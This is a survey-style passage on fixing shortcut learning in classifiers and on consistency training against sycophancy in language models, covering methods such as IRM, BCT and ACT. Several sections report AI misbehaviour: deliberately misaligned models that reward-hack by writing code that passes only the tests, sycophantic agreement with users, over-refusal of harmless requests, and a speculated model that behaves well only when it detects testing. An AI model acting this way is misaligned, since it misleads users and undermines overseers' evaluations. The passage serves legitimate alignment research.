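On Waterbirds, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. The average favours the shortcut because it mostly reflects the groups in which the background is a good guide. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on both image datasets but failed on the sentence dataset. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it emphasised the rare group too much, at the expense of the others.

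The gains on the photographs and sentences show that the method also works on shortcuts that nobody planted. But in all three cases the researchers already knew the spurious pattern and had labels for it.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the standard way, then replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Fitting the new layer is only a logistic regression, which takes minutes even on data the size of ImageNet.

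On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose by 41.4 points and average accuracy fell by 4.0. Worst-group accuracy improved less on text, by 8.8 points on MultiNLI and 14.5 on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

This result suggests that standard training had already produced features for recognising the birds, and that the last layer gave too much weight to the background. A second test supports this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on the ordinary test images but 94 percent when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5 percent.

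The bird features may have come partly from ImageNet, on which the networks had been pretrained. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder pattern in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent. A new last layer could still recover the harder pattern with high accuracy if that pattern was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did less well with vehicles, which Shah and colleagues had used. When the digit matched the label in only 99 percent of the training images, a new last layer could recover the vehicles too.

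So a network may represent a pattern without using it in its predictions. The new layer shows only that the information was available to a simple classifier with the right training examples, not that the original model used the pattern.

Other spurious patterns are harder to remove by retraining the last layer. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape only 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0 to 65.1 percent. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised shape-following to 81.4 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy to 60.3 percent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious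 Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

Group labels require someone to name the spurious pattern. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that requires only a record of which source, or "environment", each example came from. In one country, 80 percent of cow photographs might show green pasture, and in another 90 percent. The link between cows and their shape should be the same in both countries, unlike the link between cows and pasture.

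IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. If Φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and R_e is the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over e of R_e(w∘Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) separately for each e

This is hard to solve directly, because checking the condition means training another classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the model's output f by a number w, which they fix at 1, and measure how quickly the loss would change if w changed:

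minimise over f: the sum over e of [ R_e(f) + λ · (the derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if making the model more or less confident would not lower its loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty was tested on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, while the digit's shape agreed with it in 75 percent of images in both. If a model followed the colour with 85 percent confidence, its confidence would match its average accuracy, but it would be overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the penalty would be positive in both. A model that followed the shape with 75 percent confidence would have no penalty in either.

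In the test environment, the colour agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. Standard training scored 87.4 percent in the training environments and 17.1 percent in the test environment, while IRM scored 70.8 and 66.9 percent. A model given no colour information scored 73.0 percent in the test environment, and the best possible score without using colour is 75 percent. IRM removed most of the reliance on colour, but its accuracy on data like the training data was nearly 17 points lower than that of standard training.

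This example has only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with more. In it, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and others have a relation that varies by environment. All features are normally distributed, and data is unlimited. If the observed input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the intended classifier when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, it relies on the varying features. If the background had 50 such features, IRM would need data from at least 51 environments, such as hospitals or countries.

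Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear models, some classifiers nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the intended classifier on almost all the training data, but in sufficiently different environments they behave like a classifier produced by standard training. If the correlations reverse in those environments, accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a classifier.

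### Carefully tuned standard training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) tested whether the special methods beat standard training when both are tuned equally well. They compared standard training with eight of these methods, including IRM and Group DRO, on seven collections of images. Each collection had several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They trained each network on all but one source and tested it on the one left out, training 45,900 networks in total.

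Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented standard training performs as well as the best methods. On four of the datasets, it beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Much of that lead may come from a larger network and random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts. But the rival methods had the same advantages in the paper's own comparison, so earlier studies had probably credited some methods with gains that came from better networks or more tuning.

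This is compatible with the large gains on Waterbirds, where the researchers defined the groups by the same pattern they varied in the test, and the training data included examples from every group. In these collections, each group is a source, and the test uses a source the model has never seen.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that choosing a method's settings requires an assumption about the test data. With the coloured digits, a developer who chose λ by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would choose no penalty, since standard training scores 87.4 percent there and IRM 70.8. Holding out a whole environment would not help either, because predicting from colour would be right 80 or 90 percent of the time there, depending on the environment, and predicting from shape only 75 percent. It would also leave just one environment for training, so IRM would have nothing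 to compare. The developer could find the better setting only by using data in which the colour misleads, and anyone who has such data already knows a good deal about the shortcut.

### Editing the training examples

Another remedy is to add examples in which the spurious pattern no longer predicts the label. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues proposed doing this for text with counterfactual edits, which Rosenfeld and colleagues describe as a way to ensure that the learned features are invariant.

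Eisenstein's toy sentences show how such edits can work. Nine in ten of the sentences about pizza are positive. Suppose an editor adds a copy of every sentence with only the verdict reversed, so that "the pizza was amazing" is paired with "the pizza was greasy", which has the opposite label. In the combined data, "pizza" occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences, so it does not predict the label by itself, but "amazing" still indicates praise. The editor supplied the missing knowledge by deciding which words express the verdict.

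Unlike group labels, these edits also neutralise patterns that nobody suspected, because anything the editor leaves unchanged appears once with each label. But the edits can create new patterns. If editors usually reversed praise by inserting "not", a model could learn to treat "not" as a sign of complaint, much as models learned a similar shortcut from MultiNLI. Training on edited examples can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment with generated pictures.

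For images, the edit can be a new background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well a network pretrained on ImageNet sorted objects into nine broad classes. Its accuracy was 92 percent when the objects were on a black background and 86 percent when they were on randomly chosen backgrounds. Retraining the last layer on a mixture of original images and images with random backgrounds improved both scores and mostly preserved accuracy on the originals. It helped little with drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, which differ from photographs mainly in ways other than background.

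An edit that removes one shortcut can strengthen another, as Li and colleagues reported in 2023. Gradient starvation is one possible mechanism. Suppose three features always match the label: the background with strength 3, an accompanying object with strength 2, and the intended pattern with strength 1. In a linear model that starts from zero, their contributions to the score are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1. The table shows those contributions at a score of 4.6, where the model gives the right label a probability of 99 percent.

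| Training data | Background | Accompanying object | Intended pattern | Score if the object then reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 2.96 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 1.97 (right) |
| Background removed | none | 3.68 | 0.92 | −2.76 (wrong) |

Removing the background nearly triples the contributions of both remaining features. When the object is misleading, the first model is still correct because the background outweighs the object, but the second model is wrong. A tester who checked only the background would count the edit as a success. The networks in the knee X-ray study similarly switched between confounding patterns.

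### Finding the shortcut without group labels

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, tried to remove the need for someone to name the spurious pattern. Their method starts with a trained network and held-out examples that have ordinary labels but no group labels. It has two steps:

1. It compares examples that the network assigns to the same class, some rightly and some wrongly, such as waterbirds and the landbirds it mistakes for waterbirds. It then searches for a small set of directions in the network's features that is enough to produce that prediction in both cases. The part of the features along those directions is the suspected shortcut.
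2. It retrains the last layer to minimise λ·L_ori/L_spu, where L_ori is the loss on the full features and L_spu is the loss when only the suspected shortcut is available. The new layer therefore has to classify the examples well while making the shortcut a poor guide to the label.

The method assumes that whatever leads a model to predict the same label for examples of different classes is irrelevant to the class. This may be wrong for some errors, such as when a model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because the two have similar shapes, since shape is an intended feature.

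Zheng and colleagues compared the method with simply retraining the last layer on the same held-out examples, balanced by class instead of by group.

| Data set | Standard: worst group / average | Last layer retrained: worst group / average | ShortcutProbe: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% / 93.3% | 90.3% / 95.0% | 90.8% / 95.0% |
| Celebrity photographs | 45.6% / 95.2% | 72.2% / 92.9% | 83.4% / 91.4% |
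| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 22.0% / 90.8% | 72.7% / 78.7% | 75.0% / 79.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 67.0% / 82.2% | 72.6% / 81.8% | 74.3% / 82.6% |
| Online comments | 58.5% / 92.2% | 76.6% / 85.8% | 79.9% / 88.5% |

On Waterbirds, the worst group gained 10.5 points, 10.0 of them from simple retraining, so detecting the shortcut added only 0.5. It added much more on the celebrity photographs. The results also depend on the choice of held-out data. The method hardly helped when Zheng and colleagues drew the examples from the Waterbirds training set, because the network classified most of them correctly and so made few informative mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues note that earlier methods depended on validation sets with many examples from the minority groups. A method can thus use knowledge of the shortcut through the make-up of its held-out data, even if nobody labels the groups.

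The standard networks in these studies ranged from 60.0 to 80.3 percent in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so gains over them are a poor way to compare methods. The final scores are much closer, at 91.4 percent for Group DRO, 92.9 for last-layer retraining with group labels and 90.8 for ShortcutProbe.

ShortcutProbe has been tested more on natural patterns than the other image methods here. On NICO, a collection of animal photographs in which each test animal appears in a setting absent from its training images, it raised accuracy from 75.9 to 90.5 percent. The X-ray result is less clearly a success. With patients grouped by diagnosis, race and sex, accuracy on the worst group rose 53 points, but average accuracy fell by almost 12.

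### Reweighting the reasoning of a language model

Language models can also learn shortcuts to the answers of reasoning problems. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use gradients to detect training examples that encourage such shortcuts. An example is suspect if its update points in a different direction from one that would help on a validation set, or if most of the update comes from the words of the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. The method gives suspect examples less weight and removes parts of their gradients.

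One of the three artificial tasks was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. In training, 70 percent of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30 percent followed the true rule. On test problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy across the tasks rose from 19.4 percent with standard training to 87.9 percent. Group DRO reached 36.0 percent and IRM 34.4 percent.

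Cao and colleagues stress that the method needs no group labels. But each task had 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, compared with only 2,000 training examples, so the validation set supplied information that the training data lacked. None of the 11 rival methods was simply trained on those 500 examples, though that comparison would have been informative. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training on such data when a developer has it.

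The method's treatment of suspect examples is also hard to justify. It removes the part of their gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This helps if the two gradients point in opposite directions, but the method also treats weakly aligned examples as suspect, and for those it removes the useful part. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and Cao and colleagues tested the method only on planted shortcuts, so the result is weak evidence of how it would work on a large language model.

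### Correcting answers about patients

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) adjusted a model's answers without changing its parameters. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether real hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word that indicated the patient's gender changed 25.1 percent of the answers, although gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

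A language model processes text in a series of layers, and one can apply its final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer that layer favours. The method compares an early layer with the last one and follows a simple rule for each summary:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, it pushes the final answer towards that preference. In most errors of this kind, the layers favour the right answer but the model writes the other one.
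- If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "no".
- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

This corrected 17.7 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 1.3 percent of the right ones. Because right answers were much more common, the net gain was 201 answers out of roughly 17,000, or a little over 1 percentage point of accuracy. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected more of the wrong answers (35.7 percent) but spoiled almost half of the right ones.

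The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent. It fell most for hypertension, from 53.5 to 38.0 percent, but rose by more than 3 points for two of the 16 diseases. The method has no information about gender, so it was not guaranteed to reduce this inconsistency. Sakib and colleagues checked whether the improvement was a side effect of correcting errors in general. The method corrected 19.8 percent of the errors that depended on the gender word, but only 4.9 percent of those that occurred with both genders. A uniform push towards the right answer corrected both kinds about equally often, so the gender-dependent errors were not easier to correct.

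In a second set of clinical notes, the model had to say whether a patient used drugs, and removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7 percent of its answers. The method reduced this to 16.8 percent. These shortcuts occur naturally in real records, so the test is more realistic than one with planted patterns. But the method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, and users have to set its strength for each model and data set. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all on biomedical text.

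## Attempts to train models to agree with themselves

Consistency training rewards a model for giving matching outputs to related inputs. Developers often supply no correct answers, because they can compare two outputs without knowing whether either is right. Researchers have used it mainly on language models, especially to reduce sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion.

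### A required relation between answers

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres and colleagues argue that this cannot capture a fault like sycophancy, because each answer may look reasonable and the fault appears only when someone compares them. They therefore score answers together. The developer chooses a relation R between inputs and a relation S that the outputs must have whenever R holds. The score φ is −1 if R holds and S does not, and 0 otherwise. Training then solves

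maximise over θ: L(θ) + λ · (the average of φ)

Here θ are the model's parameters, L is the ordinary objective, such as the log-probability of the right answers in the training data, and λ sets how much consistency counts. For an invariance, S holds if the outputs are the same, and for an equivariance, it holds if they differ in a way that matches the change in the inputs. For sycophancy, R holds between two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different opinions, and S holds if the two answers mean the same thing.

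Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, either plainly or after saying "I think it's Sydney", and the model always answers either Canberra or Sydney. The ordinary training data contains only the plain question. The table shows the objective for three models, with λ = 1.

| Chance of "Canberra", plain question | Chance of "Canberra", after the opinion | Ordinary objective | Average φ | Total |
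|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 99% | 1% | −0.01 | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| 1% | 1% | −4.61 | −0.02 | −4.63 |

The ordinary objective gives the same score to the first model and the second, which is sycophantic. The consistency score favours the first model over the second, but gives the same score to the first and the third, which always answers Sydney. Only the sum of the two favours the first model over both others.

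Without the ordinary objective, the outcome depends on the model's initial probabilities. If the model answers Canberra with probability a to the plain question and b after the opinion, its answers agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Raising either probability increases agreement only if the other is above one half. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, lowering a improves agreement four times as fast as raising b. Training on agreement alone would therefore make the model give the sycophantic answer to the plain question more often. One way to prevent this is to treat the answer to the plain question as fixed and train only the other answer to match it.

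### Why agreement alone is not enough

A model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues recognise this problem, and the ordinary training objective largely solves it because such a model fits the training data badly.

A shortcut is harder to exclude because it fits the training data. Suppose a developer pairs each photograph of a cow with its mirror image and trains a classifier to give both the same label. A classifier that detects grass meets this requirement because the grass is in both pictures. It fails if the developer instead pairs a cow on grass with the same cow pasted onto sand. The second kind of pair needs no label, but someone has to know that the background should not matter. The methods that target a known spurious pattern require the same knowledge.

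### Training away a user's suggestion

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) tested the one-sided version on GPT-3.5. The researchers had the model reason step by step about a multiple-choice question, then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. They trained the model to produce its original reasoning in response to the new prompt. This method, BCT, uses the model's own answers as targets, whether or not they are right.

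The researchers picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct and a model could not succeed by rejecting every suggestion. Half of the 20,000 training examples were general instructions, which the researchers included to preserve the model's other abilities. For comparison, they also trained GPT-3.5 on its own answers to plain questions.

They then tested the models on new sets of questions, using the suggested answer and eight other influences that were absent from training. The table shows how much more often a model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed the model toward it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

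| Influence | GPT-3.5 | Trained on its own plain answers | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| A worked example has the wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks the right answer in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
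| The two options swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight influences absent from training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The average for the untrained influences fell by 16 points, though training on plain answers also produced about 5 points of that drop. The model became less sensitive to the black square, a planted spurious pattern, even though training had only involved users' suggestions. Using many paraphrases of the suggestions in training reduced the untrained influences to 63 percent of their original strength, compared with 80 percent when every suggestion had the same wording.

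BCT had almost no effect on models' sensitivity to the order of options. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore. There is also no neutral version to use as a target, since options always come in some order.

Greater consistency about users' opinions also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases. The researchers asked each question in ten wordings and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if they are all the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. The entropy was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 bits after either kind of training.

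Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, about as much as it did with the comparison training. On tasks where the model was supposed to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, so the model had apparently learned to ignore some text it should have followed.

### Matching outputs or internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts inside the network. Their method, ACT, makes the network's activations, the numbers that it computes while reading a prompt, match those for the plain prompt. It minimises the average of

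‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the words at the end that both prompts share. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. ACT trains on prompts alone and never uses an answer.

They first checked whether matching activations could help. When they copied the activations for the plain prompt into a small model as it processed the prompt with the user's opinion, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

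The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested, followed by their accuracy with no suggestion. Both figures are for MMLU, a test made up of multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
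| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Much of the sycophancy remained after BCT. The larger Gemma 3 chose the suggested wrong option 32 percent of the time before training and about 20 percent after. If it had ignored the suggestion and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen that option about 6 percent of the time, so the training removed a little under half of the excess.

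Irpan and colleagues describe the suggested answers as wrong in both training and the test. A model that learned to reject every suggestion would also do well on this test, so a good result is weaker evidence that a model has learned to ignore suggestions than a good result with Chua and colleagues' random suggestions.

Training a model on its own answers also avoids outdated training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5. Both BCT and ACT made models more resistant to hostile prompts, though BCT made some of them refuse harmless requests more often.

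BCT and ACT reach similar results in different ways. During BCT, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart, and ACT hardly reduced the loss that BCT minimises.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) added two more internal targets. One matches how much each attention head draws on each earlier word, and the other matches the activations inside the network's feed-forward layers. Averaged over five models, training on the first target reduced the effect of biasing cues on one sycophancy test to 1.9 percent of its original size, and training on the second reduced it to 19 percent. Both reduced the effect considerably more than BCT did.

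BCT did better on faults that develop over a conversation. Gemma 3 writes replies that sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT almost eliminated these replies, while all three internal methods made them more frequent. Gautam and colleagues explain that internal matching needs corresponding words in the two prompts, and a plain request has nothing that corresponds to a long series of rejections. They also found that training the model to stay calm and engaged under rejection made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, where continued engagement is the wrong response.

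*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* presents another method from 2026. According to Africa and Mani (2026) in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the method matches only how often a behaviour occurs, rather than whole responses or activations.

### Training models that already have a fault

BCT and ACT assume that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that they could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to prevent this. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They made 108 deliberately misaligned models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each one of four faults:

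- **Reward hacking:** exploiting loopholes in how answers are graded, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mention the ambience.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

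They then applied seven methods. Five of them produce new training answers from the faulty model itself:

1. Self-confidence generates three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per word.
2. Diverse decoding generates three answers by different search procedures, and a separate model picks the best.
3. Multi-view consistency asks for a direct answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a data format. It keeps the direct answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
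4. Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
5. Self-rewarding has the model grade its own answer and adds the grade to the training text.

The other two methods are BCT and ACT. Only multi-view consistency, BCT and ACT directly require outputs or activations to match across related prompts, so the study covers more than consistency training as Pres and colleagues use the term.

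The table shows how often each fault occurred before this training, the share of training runs in which it became less frequent, and the average change in percentage points. The last three columns leave out the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it shrank | Change, first five methods | Change, BCT | Change, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
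| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased, while sycophancy usually increased. Individual results varied widely. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

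The large reductions from BCT and ACT may have occurred because the models lost most of their abilities, including the ability to exploit a loophole. These models averaged 26 and 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent, while models trained by the other five methods averaged about 52 percent. BCT did not cause this loss of ability in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so the problem may lie in this particular implementation.

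None of the seven methods had a statistically significant effect on the spurious correlation. This is to be expected of the methods that compare or choose among answers to the same review. The review mentions the ambience whichever answer the model gives, so agreement among the answers cannot reveal that the model relies on the word.

Africa and Mani also proved that choosing among a model's own answers by score makes a fault worse if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. Suppose 60 percent of the answers in the higher-scoring half are faulty, and 40 percent in the lower half. The highest-scoring of three random answers comes from the higher half seven times out of eight, so it is faulty 57.5 percent of the time instead of 50. In most of their experiments, however, the score had little relation to the fault, so choosing by score explains little of the change.

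In a control experiment, the researchers trained faulty models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, so much of the improvement under the first five methods probably comes from retraining on the model's own answers. Sycophancy hardly changed on average (−0.7 points), which suggests that selecting or refining answers is what made it grow. This inference is weaker, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042).

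Africa and Mani propose that these methods suppress unstable faults and reinforce stable ones. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms. As evidence, they report that answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed from each other about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two different models, and the theory is about how stable a fault is within a single model.

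The results also changed with model size. In all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew, by 23.0 points on average, and emergent misalignment shrank, by 22.2. The spurious correlation shrank in nine of the runs. Larger models may exploit loopholes more stably, but this is only a hypothesis because each condition had one random seed.

The growth in sycophancy is compatible with the earlier successes because Irpan and colleagues started with models that normally answered plain questions well, whereas Africa and Mani started with models that had learned to confirm whatever the user proposed. Previous training also mattered. Under the first five methods, sycophancy grew by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed (−0.2) in the version trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency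 training and testing the model again afterwards.

### The case for consistency training

Pres and colleagues argue that many known failures of models are specific inconsistencies, and that one general method could replace a separate remedy for each. They do not want models to be perfectly consistent. The consistency relation can also link a model's behaviour to the model's own description of that behaviour. For example, if a model's stated accuracy is about 70 percent, it should be right about that often, though checking this requires the correct answers.

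One objection is that the method only replaces the problem of specifying good answers with that of specifying how answers should relate to each other. Pres and colleagues reply that it is easier to judge whether two answers are consistent than to write a good one, and that language models can do much of the judging. Their reply is plausible for a user's stated opinion, which developers can add or remove at will. It is less convincing for paraphrases, since automatic checks accepted some reworded arithmetic problems that human checkers rejected. Training on such problems paired with the originals would teach the model to give the same answer to different questions.

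A model might also score well on consistency without being useful, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues would prevent this by also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or by limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. These measures discourage empty answers, but a model that relies on a shortcut can still give helpful, specific ones.

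Consistency may also reduce performance when the answer should depend on context. Pres and colleagues leave open how large this reduction is, and argue that in high-stakes uses a more predictable model could be worth some loss of accuracy. The consistency relation can allow for legitimate differences, for example by letting answers vary with users' explicitly stated preferences.

Another objection is that researchers have often built structure into networks by hand, only for more general networks trained on more data to outperform them. Pres and colleagues reply that their constraint applies to a model's behaviour and does not restrict its architecture.

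The most speculative concern Pres and colleagues raise is that a model under pressure to be consistent everywhere might form a stable representation of itself. It could then recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only during the test. They answer that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report an intention to deceive, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency checks cover more situations. They still consider separate tests for deception essential.
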